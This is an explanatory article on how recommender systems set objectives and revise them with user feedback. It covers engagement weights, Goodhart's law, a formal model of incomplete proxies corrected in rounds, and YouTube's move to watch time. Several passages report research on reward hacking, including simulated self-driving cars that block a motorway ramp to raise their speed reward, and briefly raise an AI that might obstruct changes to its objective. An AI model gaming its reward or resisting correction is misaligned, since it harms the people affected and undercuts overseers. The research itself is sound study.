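# Correcting a recommender system by revising its objective in response to user feedback

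## How a recommender's objective is set and how user feedback can revise it

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a particular person, usually without a request from that person. Recommenders pick the posts in a social media feed, the next video on a video site, the songs in a streaming playlist and many of the products on a shop's front page. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) contrasts them with search engines, which need a query. The paper points out that this difference matters for news, because people can't search for an event they haven't heard of.

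Engineers build a recommender system to increase a measurable quantity, called its objective. People may want a feed to help them keep up with friends, or to pass half an hour without regretting it afterwards, but these goals are harder to measure. Engineers therefore choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that tends to correlate with what they care about. The usual proxy is engagement, meaning the actions a user takes on an item, such as clicking it, liking it or watching it to the end. Engineers can't avoid the problem by doing without an objective. As Stray and colleagues observe, a rule against false news doesn't determine which true stories to show. A more modest remedy is to ask users what they think of the results and revise the objective based on their answers.

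### From predictions to a ranking

Meta (2023) described how Instagram selects posts for Explore, the page where people discover new posts. Billions of posts are eligible, far too many to score on each visit, so the system narrows them in stages. Several retrieval sources each select hundreds of candidates, such as posts that are popular locally or resemble ones the user has saved. A lightweight model ranks the thousands of candidates and passes about a hundred to a heavier neural network, which estimates the probability that the user will respond to each post in various ways, such as clicking, liking or pressing "see less". The final stage removes or demotes potentially harmful posts and applies layout rules, such as never showing the same author twice in a row.

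The heavy network produces many predictions per post, and a feed needs one order. A formula that Meta calls the value model, and whose more general name is the value function, combines them into a single score:

score = W(click) × P(click) + W(like) × P(like) − W(see less) × P(see less) + …

The network learns from past behaviour to estimate each P for one user and one post. Each W is a weight, and choosing the weights requires judgement because they determine how many clicks a like is worth and how much annoyance it takes to outweigh both.

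The table compares two hypothetical posts that are candidates for the top spot in one user's feed. The first three columns show the predicted probabilities, and the last two show the scores, first without the survey answer and then with the survey answer given a weight of 2.

| | Like | Comment | Good survey answer | Score (weights 1, 15, 0) | Score (weights 1, 15, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 1.45 |
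| Post B | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 1.61 |

With a weight of 1 on likes and 15 on comments, post A scores 0.10 + 15 × 0.05 = 0.85 and post B scores 0.06 + 15 × 0.01 = 0.21. Most of A's score comes from a 5 percent chance of a comment. Now suppose the platform adds a third term, the predicted probability that the user would rate the post well in a survey. B leads on that term by 0.40 and trails on the other two weighted terms combined by 0.64, so it ranks above A once the survey weight exceeds 0.64 / 0.40 = 1.6. This changes the ranking without changing the posts or the predictions. The new signal was necessary because A is ahead on both likes and comments, so no positive weights on those two alone could have put B first.

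Real weights can be just as lopsided. Twitter published part of its formula in 2023. CSMaP, a research centre on social media and politics at New York University, reported that a like counted half as much as a retweet, while a reply that drew a response from the tweet's author counted as much as 75 retweets. The platform, now called X, still ranks its "For You" feed by a weighted combination of predicted engagements, according to the explanation published with its code. X published its working weights in August 2026. Copying a post's link counted 40 times as much as a like, according to the Russian trade-press report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026).

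Negative signals can carry even larger weights. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a December 2026 thread by Mick, a user who reads each release of the code, lists a weight of −55.72 for "not interested" and 0.708 for a like. With those weights, raising the predicted probability of "not interested" by one percentage point cancels a rise of about 79 points in the predicted probability of a like. Revising the objective, in the narrow sense of changing its weights, is routine. Mick reports that the "not interested" weight was −43.2 in August and changed four times between then and December.

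Explore has hundreds of such adjustable numbers. Meta's engineers tune some of them by Bayesian optimisation, which tries out settings on live traffic and uses each result to pick the next setting. The engineers themselves choose the numbers to adjust, one goal metric to raise and minimum levels for other metrics. The search can then run for more than a month.

A new weight also affects only the posts that reach the heavy network. The light model in Meta's funnel learns from which posts the heavy network's stage ranked at the top, so it should eventually adjust to new weights. But the retrieval network learns to predict engagement. If people would praise a post in a survey but seldom like it, the funnel may therefore drop the post before the survey term can raise its score.

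### The signals a platform can use

Much of what outsiders know about signals other than engagement comes from *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024). The organisers drafted 20 propositions from public information and their own experience, which 18 people then discussed and refined in an eight-hour workshop, looking for consensus. The participants represented seven large platforms, three universities and one institute, and included former employees of an eighth platform. Afterwards the authors added relevant public evidence where they could find it, much of it from leaked Facebook documents. Some claims rest only on the word of an unnamed platform, which outsiders can't check, though the presence of people from rival companies offers some reassurance.

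Their classification starts with engagement, which includes passive traces such as how long a user lingers on a post. Engagement is evidence of revealed preference, what people's behaviour suggests they want. Participants thought some kinds of engagement were more informative than others. In their experience, long comments were more strongly associated with later visits than short ones, and bookmarking or following more strongly than a casual tap.

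An item's quality scores, such as those for spam, toxicity or informativeness, are the same for every viewer. Some come from paid raters, others from classifiers trained on human labels, and a few from hand-written rules.

An item-level survey asks a sample of users about one post they have just seen, such as whether it was worth their time. The answers are stated preferences, meaning what people say they want when asked. Few users see these surveys, so platforms train a model to predict how the others would have answered, and they can include that prediction in the value function just as they include predicted likes. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already did this. The predictions are weak. One platform reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 with real answers. Surveys have a clear advantage over clicks because the platform chooses at random whom to ask, whereas a small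 minority of users produces most of the likes and comments. The wording of the question matters a great deal. Workshop participants found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and "worth your time" was too low a bar to separate good posts from very good ones.

User-level surveys ask about a person's overall experience, attitudes or well-being. They come closest to what a critic of social media would want to know, but they are the hardest to use because the answers cannot be attributed to any single post and changes to ranking barely affect them. For broad outcomes such as well-being or polarisation, Cunningham and colleagues put the typical effect below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. They warn that this does not prove platforms have no such effects, since an experiment on individual users misses, for example, how publishers respond to ranking.

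The remaining signal is the user control, a setting or button that lets people directly change what they see. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* describes two, "Not Interested" on each post and "Tune Your Algorithm". It also lists likes among the ways to customise the page. Cunningham and colleagues would count a like as engagement, because other people can see it, whereas a control directly affects what a feed shows. A button's effect depends on its weight in the ranking formula. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the high weight that Twitter's 2023 formula gave to negative feedback, because it let users improve their feeds by marking what they did not want. But on most platforms, only a few percent of users use any control beyond following an account.

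### Four levels of objective

"The platform maximises engagement" can mean several things. Cunningham and colleagues separate four levels at which a metric can serve as an objective:

| Level | What it governs | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Company goal ("topline") | What the whole company, or a team, aims for | Daily users, revenue, share of views going to rule-breaking posts |
| Team goal ("holdback") | What a team's changes achieved over 6 to 12 months, against a holdout group | Difference in daily users, views or quality |
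| Launch test | Whether to release one change, after 1 to 2 weeks of experiment | Difference in clicks, views or quality |
| Value function | The order of posts in one person's feed | Predicted click, predicted quality |

A holdout group consists of users whom the company keeps on the old system to measure a change's long-term effects. These can be the opposite of the short-term effects. Facebook once gave a random group of users a ranking formula with fewer quality terms, which mostly meant they saw more clickbait and ad-filled pages. After a month, those users were more active by most metrics, with views up by about 0.4 percent. After two years, they were less active than everyone else. A launch test alone would have given the company grounds to remove the quality terms.

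User feedback can enter at any of the four levels. To use a survey in the value function, the company needs a model that predicts each user's answer to each post, which introduces error. In a launch test, the company needs only the average answers of users with the change and users without it, so real answers from a sample are enough. However, the company can then use the survey only to accept or reject changes that somebody has already thought of.

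### Why engagement became the default

Most large platforms now rank mainly by predicted engagement. Instagram and Twitter switched to it in 2016 and Reddit in 2021. It works by the companies' own measures. When Facebook gave some users a feed in roughly chronological order, their time on the site was down 3 percent after ten days and still falling when the test stopped. The losses were larger in three-month experiments in 2020, when time spent fell by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram. Twitter began keeping a holdout group on a chronological feed in 2016, and those users saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day. Several platforms at the workshop reported that retention (whether people keep coming back) was also substantially lower without engagement ranking, and that the gap lasted for months or years.

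These numbers overstate what predicted engagement does by itself. Users on the ordinary feed got the full production formula, including its quality terms, and the chronological feeds usually had some filters too. The tests also changed the feed only for viewers, so they don't measure how people who write posts adapt once a whole platform ranks this way.

Time spent also doesn't show whether that time was worthwhile. Many participants had found that posts with high predicted engagement tended to score worse on quality, especially in politics and health. They also generally believed that adding quality terms to the objective raises long-run retention, and several platforms had a survey model whose predictions correlated with retention. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence on this last point. If the participants are right, a company has commercial reasons to look beyond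 engagement, though its results may be worse in the first month.

### Changing the objective on purpose

In *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, Stray (2020) proposes a general procedure based on two companies that had already revised their objectives with the help of surveys. YouTube had moved from clicks to watch time and then to user satisfaction, and Facebook had adopted a goal of "meaningful social interactions" in 2018. In Stray's procedure, the company first decides whom the change is meant to benefit and involves them in the process. Together they choose a metric, which makes a vague concern definite. The company then uses the metric either to measure the performance of the team that runs the system or as a term in the algorithm. Finally, it evaluates the outcome for actual people and adjusts, which may mean replacing the metric. Stray wants the whole process to be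 visible to outsiders.

Managers can also make changes that adjusting weights could not, though this option is easy to overlook. For example, a product team responsible for its users' well-being might decide to replace personalised ranking with a chronological list.

Stray considers user controls essential but not sufficient. Most users leave the defaults alone, so he argues that the defaults have to be good. He adds that choices which suit each person separately can still have bad results for a community, as with any public good.

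Stray had limited evidence for his proposal. He reconstructed both cases from public posts, interviews and earnings calls, and found no record that either company had consulted the users it meant to help, nor any published evaluation of the results. He therefore had no large-platform example of the steps that most distinguish his procedure from ordinary product management, which are involving people at the start and measuring their outcomes at the end. He did cite a project far smaller than a feed with a billion readers, in which researchers worked with a food charity to decide where donations should go. Drivers, donors and recipients each helped build a model of their own priorities, and the models then voted.

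In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) examined what companies had done across a wider set of cases and found a simpler routine of three steps: identify, operationalise, adjust. For example, early recommenders ranked items by the chance of a click, which favoured lurid headlines over the content behind them. Designers identified this problem as clickbait and then needed a way to detect it. They began with simple measures, such as how long a reader stayed on the page before coming back, and later trained classifiers on examples that people had labelled as clickbait, which worked better. To adjust the system, engineers can add the new measure to the model's training, give preference to launches that improve it, or rank offending items lower when serving the feed.

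The same paper criticizes this routine as reactive. Companies take up problems one at a time, often after the harm has spread, and each round of research, labelling and training takes months if not years. Fixing one problem may also create another that is harder to measure. For example, optimizing for time in the app instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but increase compulsive use. Users seldom take part, so the problems that get attention are those that system designers and their friends happen to see.

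Some of this is unavoidable, because nobody can write a survey question about a harm that nobody has noticed. The complaint about who notices harms is harder to answer, and item-level surveys only partly address it because the company still writes the questions. Stray and colleagues suggest methods less tied to individual posts, such as showing people a summary of their past month's use and asking them to reflect on it before saying how happy they are with it.

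### Goodhart's law

Even if the company finds a better signal, its meaning may change once the system optimises it. This is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) define a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy. In their basic model, somebody cares about a goal G, can observe only a metric M, and keeps whatever scores above some threshold on M. For a feed, the threshold is the score a post needs to appear, and raising it means optimising harder. They distinguish four ways the relationship between goal and metric can fail.

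The regressional form arises from measurement error alone. If M equals G plus noise, then picking the highest M also favors high noise. For example, the survey models' predictions have a correlation of 0.2 with users' real answers. If the two follow a joint bell curve, posts with predictions three standard deviations above the mean will, on average, get real answers only 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 standard deviations above the mean. Ranking by the prediction still beats ranking at random, but the gain is much smaller than the scores suggest. Manheim and Garrabrant hold that this happens with every inexact metric.

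In the extremal form of Goodhart's law, selecting for a measure pushes the system into a range where the measure's old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Wide reach may be a fair sign of a good post over the ordinary range. But in an internal Facebook analysis from 2020, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, posts in the top 1 to 2 percent by reach drew more "bad for the world" survey answers than average and fewer "good for the world" ones.

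The causal form arises when someone acts on a metric that is correlated with the goal but does not cause it. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) notes that changing the metric may then fail to affect the goal. For example, people who comment a lot may also return more often, because keen users do both. A team that responds to this correlation by raising the weight on comments will get more comments, but perhaps no more return visits. Platforms face this problem in practice. Cunningham and colleagues report that estimates of the best weights from observational data are precise but biased by unobserved differences between users, and that experiments large and long enough to do better can test only a few of the possible weightings.

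The adversarial form involves other people with their own aims. In 2019 Facebook found that administrators abroad, mainly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. They mainly copied and reposted material that had already drawn high engagement. People can also manipulate feedback channels, as when groups of users report posts to bury them. Some platforms respond by capping such signals or scoring how much they trust each user's reports. On X, according to Mick's reading of the code, labeling a post as fishing for replies can cancel the points for its predicted replies, though he could not confirm that the last setting needed for this was on.

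*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, a reply to an earlier version of the scheme, objects that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional form does not seem to be what the original law was about. The second objection is historically fair, since Goodhart wrote about relationships that break under pressure, whereas noise is there from the start. The broad scheme is still useful for revising a recommender because its categories call for different repairs. More survey data, for example, will reduce noise but do little about a page administrator who is studying the formula.

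*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak version of the law, in which over-optimizing a metric is useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it does harm. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between metric and goal, meaning how common very large errors are. Harm is more likely when the tail is long. For a feed, this suggests that a survey model wildly wrong about a few posts is more worrying than one slightly wrong about everything, because the ranking system will put those few posts at the top.

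### Feedback loops

The other risk builds up over time through a feedback loop, a cycle in which a system's outputs shape the data it then learns from. Explore's loop is fast because Meta retrains its ranking models as often as every hour on new data about what people did with the posts the previous version showed them. If the model underrates some kind of post, few people see it and can like it, so the next version has little evidence of the error. Random surveys correct for some users clicking far more than others, but not for this loop, because they too cover only posts that somebody saw.

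Months of a certain kind of feed may also change a person's tastes, and their later clicks and survey answers will reflect that change. If survey scores rise, a company cannot tell from the scores alone whether the feed has become closer to what users originally wanted or whether users have come to want what the feed shows them.

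## A mathematical model of an incomplete objective corrected in rounds

Any objective that designers write for a feed leaves out something they care about. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analysed the harm such an omission can do and when regularly revising the objective can make up for it. Their model has one designer, one optimiser and perfect measurement, so it is much simpler than a platform. But their results are proved from explicit assumptions that one can check against what platforms do.

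### The model

A state of the world is a list of L numbers, s₁ to s_L, one for each attribute the designer cares about. The designer's utility U(s) rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Attributes draw on the same limited resources, such as users' attention and screen space. A function R(s), which also rises with every attribute, measures the resources a state uses. A state is feasible only if R(s) is within a fixed budget and each attribute i is at least b_i, its minimum value.

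The designer cannot change the world directly or describe all of U to the optimiser, so they pick J attributes, where J < L, and write a proxy that depends only on those. The optimiser then moves the state gradually through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible. The model places no other restriction on the path, so nothing protects the attributes the designer left out.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a feed that has four attributes: ad revenue (A), engagement quality (B), content diversity (C) and community well-being (D). Utility is their sum, and the budget is A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100. Because of the squares, each further unit of an attribute uses more of the budget than the last. Ad revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers therefore use A + B as the proxy.

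Suppose the feed starts out roughly chronological, with little revenue and plenty of diversity and well-being (A = B = 2 and C = D = 6.78). These values use the whole budget and give a utility of 17.56. No attribute can fall below zero. To keep the arithmetic short, suppose also that the optimiser keeps A equal to B and C equal to D. The table shows how the feed changes as the proxy rises.

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy (A + B) | Utility (A + B + C + D) |
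|---|---|---|---|
| 2.00 | 6.78 | 4.00 | 17.56 |
| 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 20.00 |
| 6.00 | 3.74 | 12.00 | 19.48 |
| 6.50 | 2.78 | 13.00 | 18.57 |
| 6.78 | 2.00 | 13.56 | 17.56 |
| 7.00 | 1.00 | 14.00 | 16.00 |
| 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimizing the incomplete objective initially raises utility to 20, the highest value any feasible state can have. Utility then falls, slowly at first, and is back at its starting level when A and B reach 6.78. The process ends with no diversity and no well-being. The proxy rises throughout, so a team that watched only the proxy would see steady progress.

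### Why a fixed incomplete objective eventually does harm

Theorem 1 explains the zeros in the last row. If the optimiser settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its floor in that state. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the optimiser could lower it slightly and use the freed budget to raise an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would then rise, so the state would not be final.

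This need not be a disaster, since an attribute's floor may be tolerable. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which it is one. If the set of states that are within budget and give at least utility u is closed and bounded for every u, then optimising any incomplete proxy will eventually bring utility down to any given level, however low, or below it, provided an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Conversely, if the condition fails, an optimiser can push some incomplete proxy to its limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

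The condition means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. The proof resembles that of Theorem 1. Among the states that give at least u, one has the highest proxy score. From there, the optimiser can still lower an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise the proxy score. The resulting state has a higher proxy score than every acceptable state, so it cannot be acceptable. An optimiser that raises the proxy score as far as possible must therefore leave the acceptable set.

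The feed example ends less badly than Theorem 2 allows, because its attributes cannot fall below zero and its utility stops falling at 14.14. Unlimited loss requires an attribute that can fall much further. Well-being might be such an attribute, if a feed can leave people worse off than they would be with no feed.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show which kinds of utility lead to this result. They define the sensitivity of an attribute as its marginal utility divided by its marginal resource cost:

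sensitivity of i = (∂U/∂s_i) / (∂R/∂s_i)

An attribute's sensitivity measures how much utility the designer would gain by devoting a little more of the budget to it. In the feed example, each extra unit of attribute i adds 1 to utility and uses 2s_i of the budget, so its sensitivity is 1/(2s_i). At the start, this is 0.25 for revenue and quality but only 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so moving resources from the second pair to the first increases utility. By the time revenue and quality reach 6.5, their sensitivity is 0.08 and that of diversity and well-being is 0.18, so the same trade reduces utility. Proposition 1 states that Theorem 2's condition holds whenever each sensitivity declines towards zero as its attribute grows. It assumes that utility and resource use are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, and that the resources used per extra unit of an attribute never fall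 below some positive minimum. The result is troubling because diminishing returns of this kind are common.

### Revising the proxy at intervals

In the second half of the paper, the designer can intervene at regular intervals of length δ. Each time, they look at how the state has changed and then keep the proxy, replace it or switch the optimiser off.

This alone guarantees very little. By Proposition 3, a designer who wants to be safe in the worst case must switch the optimiser off immediately, which yields zero gain. Otherwise, the optimiser may raise an attribute in the proxy at a tiny rate ε while reducing an omitted one at the enormous rate 1/ε, so that utility collapses before the first check even though the proxy is rising.

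Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the optimiser is efficient. It may lower diversity, for example, but only to raise the proxy. Formally, it never moves to a state if another feasible state scores at least as well on the proxy, changes no attribute by more, and changes at least one by less.

When the optimiser is efficient, the choice of attributes determines whether its first steps increase utility. Under Theorem 3, the designer should include in the proxy the J attributes with the highest sensitivities, provided these are strictly higher than the rest, and treat the others as fixed at their current values. Within some distance of the current state, any increase in the proxy then also increases utility, because the optimiser moves resources from attributes where they add less utility to attributes where they add more. This gain grows in proportion to the distance moved,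 while the error from treating sensitivities as constant grows with the square of that distance, so the gain exceeds the error as long as the steps are short.

Proposition 4 turns this into a condition on speed. If the state moves at a rate of at most ε, it travels no further than ε × δ between two checks. As long as that distance stays inside the safe region of Theorem 3, every round improves utility. The designer can repeat the procedure, choosing new attributes each time, until the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive.

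Suppose that A and B in the feed each rise by one unit a month. If the designer first checks after three months, all four attributes are at 5 and utility has risen by 2.44. The designer should then switch the optimiser off, because no proxy can improve on this state. If the first check comes after four and a half months, A and B are at 6.5 and utility is 18.57, so only 1.00 of the gain is left. The rest is gone less than ten days later. Utility falls faster the longer the designer waits, by 0.52 in the month when A and B go from 5 to 6 and by 3.48 in the month when they go from 6 to 7.

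In the model, the designer can still recover after a late check. At 6.5, diversity and well-being have become the most sensitive attributes, so the designer can make C + D the new proxy, and the optimiser will move the feed back towards 5. This works because the model allows the feed to return to any feasible state. Restoring the old weights may not bring back careful publishers or users' trust once a real feed has lost them.

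The same proxy, C + D, would have been a mistake at the beginning. Raising diversity and well-being from 6.78 to 6.90 each would have lowered revenue and quality by 0.45 each, leaving utility at 16.89. Utility would have fallen from the first step, so no check could have come early enough to produce a gain. Utility counts all four attributes equally, but the feed already has a lot of C and D and very little of A and B. A critic of engagement ranking would probably still choose C and D. The right choice of proxy depends on the current state, so it can change even if nobody's values do.

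Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider one other remedy, forbidding the optimiser from affecting anything outside the proxy. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in utility (Proposition 2), but there may be few such gains. If the feed has to keep C and D at 6.78, A and B are already as high as the remaining budget allows, so no gain is possible.

Combining the two remedies works better. In each round of the procedure in Proposition 5, the designer picks the most and the least sensitive attribute and holds the rest constant. In the feed example, a first round on revenue and diversity brings both to 5 and utility to 18.78. A second round on quality and well-being brings utility to 20. The procedure provably always converges to the best feasible state, assuming that utility has diminishing returns (U is concave) and resource costs do not (R is convex). This is the paper's strongest result but also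 the hardest to apply, because the optimiser must hold constant many attributes that nobody has listed. Meta's tuning of Explore uses a limited version of the idea, with minimum levels that protect only the listed metrics.

### How well platforms meet the conditions

Improvement is therefore guaranteed only if the designer sees the whole state, knows which attributes currently matter most and acts quickly relative to the optimiser. The optimiser must also waste nothing and leave the designer free to change the objective.

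Seeing the whole state is the most demanding of these. In the model, the designer cannot put every attribute into the proxy but can observe all of them when deciding whether to step in. On a platform, whatever makes an attribute hard to include in the objective usually makes it hard to observe as well. Well-being is missing from both the objective and the review because nobody can measure it well.

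Suppose the designer in the feed example can see revenue, quality and diversity but not well-being. Watching A + B + C, they would let the first round run until A and B reached 6.32. That is past the peak, but utility, at 18.97, is still higher than at the start. If they then kept revising the proxy as long as they saw room for improvement, the three visible attributes would end at 5.77 and well-being at zero. Utility would be 17.32, lower than before any optimisation. Correction by someone who never sees well-being amounts to one long optimisation of A + B + C, so Theorem 1 applies to it as to any other incomplete objective. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) poses the wider question of whether success on the proxies a learner observes extends to ones it has not observed.

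Noise can also hide a decline in utility. As A and B go from 5 to 6, the proxy rises by 20 percent and utility falls by 2.6 percent. A survey would have to be precise to detect this decline, and platforms' surveys are not. Survey models predict item-level answers poorly, and changes to ranking barely move the answers to user-level questions. Failing to notice the decline does little harm at first, because utility is nearly flat around its peak, but becomes dangerous as the decline steepens.

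To choose the right attributes, the designer must also know the sensitivities, meaning how much utility a bit more of each attribute adds and how much of the others must be given up to get it. Platforms face the same difficulty when they choose weights, and their estimates are rough. The model also has a single designer, whose utility includes ad revenue. A user who cares only about the other three attributes gets a utility of 15.56 from the starting state and only 15 from the designer's optimum. Along the path in the table, such a user would want to stop when A and B reach 3.16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining several people's preferences to future work, along with uncertain preferences and the limits of human rationality. Their utility function also never changes, whereas a feed may change what its users want.

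How quickly a platform can correct its objective is limited more by how long a harm takes to appear than by how fast its ranking models retrain. The models retrain much faster than anyone can build a new survey model, but the weights in the value function change only when engineers, or a tuning run they have set up, change them. In Facebook's test of a ranking with fewer quality terms, the harm showed after two years but not after one month. Checking such a change every week doesn't help if the weekly figures look good. In the model's terms, δ is then closer to two years, and the only way to keep ε × δ small is to make ε small. For a platform, that means releasing changes to a few users first and keeping holdout groups for a long time.

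The same experiment casts doubt on the efficiency assumption. An efficient optimiser lowers quality only when doing so improves the proxy. The users who got lower-quality feeds also ended up less active, so on that evidence the change had gained nothing. This is much milder than the wanton destruction in Proposition 3, but it does suggest that optimising a short-term measure can waste resources by the standard of the long-term one.

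The last condition is technically the easiest for a company to meet, since platforms already change their weights routinely. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have in mind a system that might obstruct changes to its objective, which a ranking formula does not do. The obstacle is more likely to be commercial. Moving the example feed back from 6.5 to 5 would raise utility but cut ad revenue by 23 percent, so a company whose managers answer for revenue every quarter has a strong reason to put off the correction. Users cannot change the shared objective themselves unless the company gives them a way.

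### What later theory adds

The 2021 model treats incompleteness as the only problem, which suggests that a designer who listed every attribute would be safe. According to Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, the philosopher Sven Neth objected that the model considers too few kinds of proxy. In *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), he discusses the conditions under which maximising a proxy does harm. Cross and colleagues took up his suggestion and studied proxies that include every attribute but weigh them wrongly. They prove that such a proxy can reduce utility to a given level if and only if that level is at least the utility of some state on the Pareto frontier, where no attribute can rise without another falling.

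On the feed's frontier, the worst states are those in which one attribute gets the entire budget and reaches 10, so utility is also 10. That is well below the 14.14 that results from ignoring two attributes. A simple proxy that includes all four attributes can still come close to this worst case. With 10A + B + C + D, revenue ends at 9.85 and each of the others at 0.99, for a utility of 12.81. Adding a survey term to a value function is therefore only part of a correction, because the weights matter as much as the choice of terms.

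The same paper also proves that a proxy can closely match the true utility function on nearly all sampled states and still have its maximum at the worst possible state. This holds for any continuous utility function, however close the match must be. The proof adds a very thin spike to the true function at the worst state. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that this construction is not very natural, and that they have shown only that such proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce them. Their results also apply in the limit of unlimited optimisation, which no feed reaches.

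In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) derive a minimum number of bits that a designer would have to communicate to make a fixed objective safe for a very capable agent. This minimum is the product of two factors. The first grows with the information needed to identify one acceptable outcome. The second is roughly the number of acceptable outcomes the designer would have to identify, since any particular one may turn out to be unattainable. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest terabytes for each outcome and perhaps millions or billions of outcomes. The main theorem makes the strong assumption that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other, but a second theorem relaxes this by letting groups of similar outcomes share a value. A feed that orders existing posts has much less scope for extreme outcomes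 than these agents, so the figures should not be applied to it.

Marklund and colleagues also prove a more encouraging theorem, which they call Goldilocks' law. However little information the designer provides, optimising some proxy to a limited degree does better than the starting point. Stopping at 5 instead of going on to 7.07 in the feed example is a close parallel. Some proxies, such as C + D, have no such stopping point. They also expect that updating the objective continually would work better than fixing it in advance. They leave open the conditions under which this would avert catastrophe, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's conditions for correction in rounds have no counterpart yet in the newer, more general theory.

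*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, shows that feedback can mislead because people often choose something for what it leads to. Its example has three states: an ordinary state worth 0, an unpleasant intermediate step worth −1, and a goal worth a large number, say 100. From the ordinary state, an agent that tries to move on reaches the intermediate step with a probability of, say, 1 percent at each attempt. After the goal, it returns to the ordinary state. Trying for the goal every time earns 0.97 per period on average. If the designer's feedback gives the intermediate step a reward of 5 because it is a sign of progress, staying there forever appears to earn 5 per period, while pursuing the goal appears to earn only about 1. The agent therefore stays at the intermediate step, where the true reward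 is −1 per period, the worst possible.

The standard method of learning rewards from people's choices can cause this error because it assumes that people compare only what they have already received. If they also consider what they expect to follow, the learned reward includes their expectations. For example, someone who wants to learn Spanish may rate first lessons highly, and a feed trained on those ratings may keep recommending first lessons. The company would probably notice and fix this, but Marklund and colleagues observe that another intermediate goal might then need another fix, and so on. In the 2021 model, each round is certain to help because the designer knows which attributes to name, whereas a designer relying on this kind of feedback could name the wrong ones in every round.

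*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) comes closest to testing the idea experimentally. Its method first trains an agent on a flawed reward function written by a person. A judge then compares the agent's behaviour with that of a reference policy, which may be an older or simpler system and need not be good. The method uses these comparisons to learn a correction that it adds to the original reward, mostly lowering it where it was too high, and the cycle repeats. The reference policy serves much the same purpose as a platform's holdout group.

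The experiments covered four simulated tasks. In one, a fleet of self-driving cars rewarded for average speed learned to block a motorway's entrance ramp so that other vehicles could not join. Across the four tasks, the repaired rewards did at least as well as every alternative within the allowed number of comparisons, and their results were more stable than those of most other methods. Repairing the flawed reward also took fewer comparisons than learning a new one from scratch. This supports the ordinary practice of amending an existing objective instead of replacing it.

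Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove that, if the judge makes no mistakes, the agent is at least as good as the reference policy once its behaviour stops changing between rounds. The judge in their experiments made random errors, but it was a program that used the true reward to score complete runs of up to 5,760 steps. Like the designer in the 2021 model, it therefore had full information about the outcome, which a user answering a question about one post lacks. Even so, in one task, giving insulin to a simulated diabetes patient, performance eventually got worse again when the agent trained on the repaired reward for longer than it had during the repairs.

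## YouTube's move from clicks to watch time to satisfaction surveys

YouTube has twice revised the main objective of its recommender because videos could do well on the old one and still disappoint viewers. It moved from clicks to watch time in 2012 and began to add satisfaction surveys about three years later. This is an example of repeated correction on a large platform, though nearly all the evidence comes from the company itself.

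### From clicks to watch time

YouTube's early recommender was designed to increase views, and a click was enough to count as a view. In a 2021 account of the system, YouTube gave the example of someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. They click on a video whose title and thumbnail suggest match footage, but it shows a fan talking about the match in a bedroom. The next recommendation leads to another fan's video. The old objective counted both clicks as successes, although neither video showed the highlights.

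In 2011 the engineer Cristos Goodrow proposed judging the system by how long people watched. Stray quotes his email to YouTube's leadership, which had the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". Goodrow reasoned that people are happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video. When YouTube announced the change in 2012, it also treated longer viewing as a sign that viewers were happier with what they had found, and said longer viewing would bring its partners more revenue.

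Views fell by 20 percent immediately when YouTube switched from clicks to watch time, and the company accepted the loss. Cunningham and colleagues cite the switch as a case where clicks fell at first but retention rose in the long run. According to Business Insider, YouTube later said that watch time had grown by 50 percent a year since the change. A growing audience would also have raised that number, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the new objective.

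Watch time became a target for managers as well as for the algorithm. YouTube aimed for a billion hours a day by 2016, and in that year its engineers found about 150 small improvements, some of which raised watch time by as little as 0.2 percent. According to Goodhart's law, optimizing a proxy this heavily tends to make it a less reliable measure of the real goal, in this case viewer satisfaction.

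### The demotion of tabloid videos

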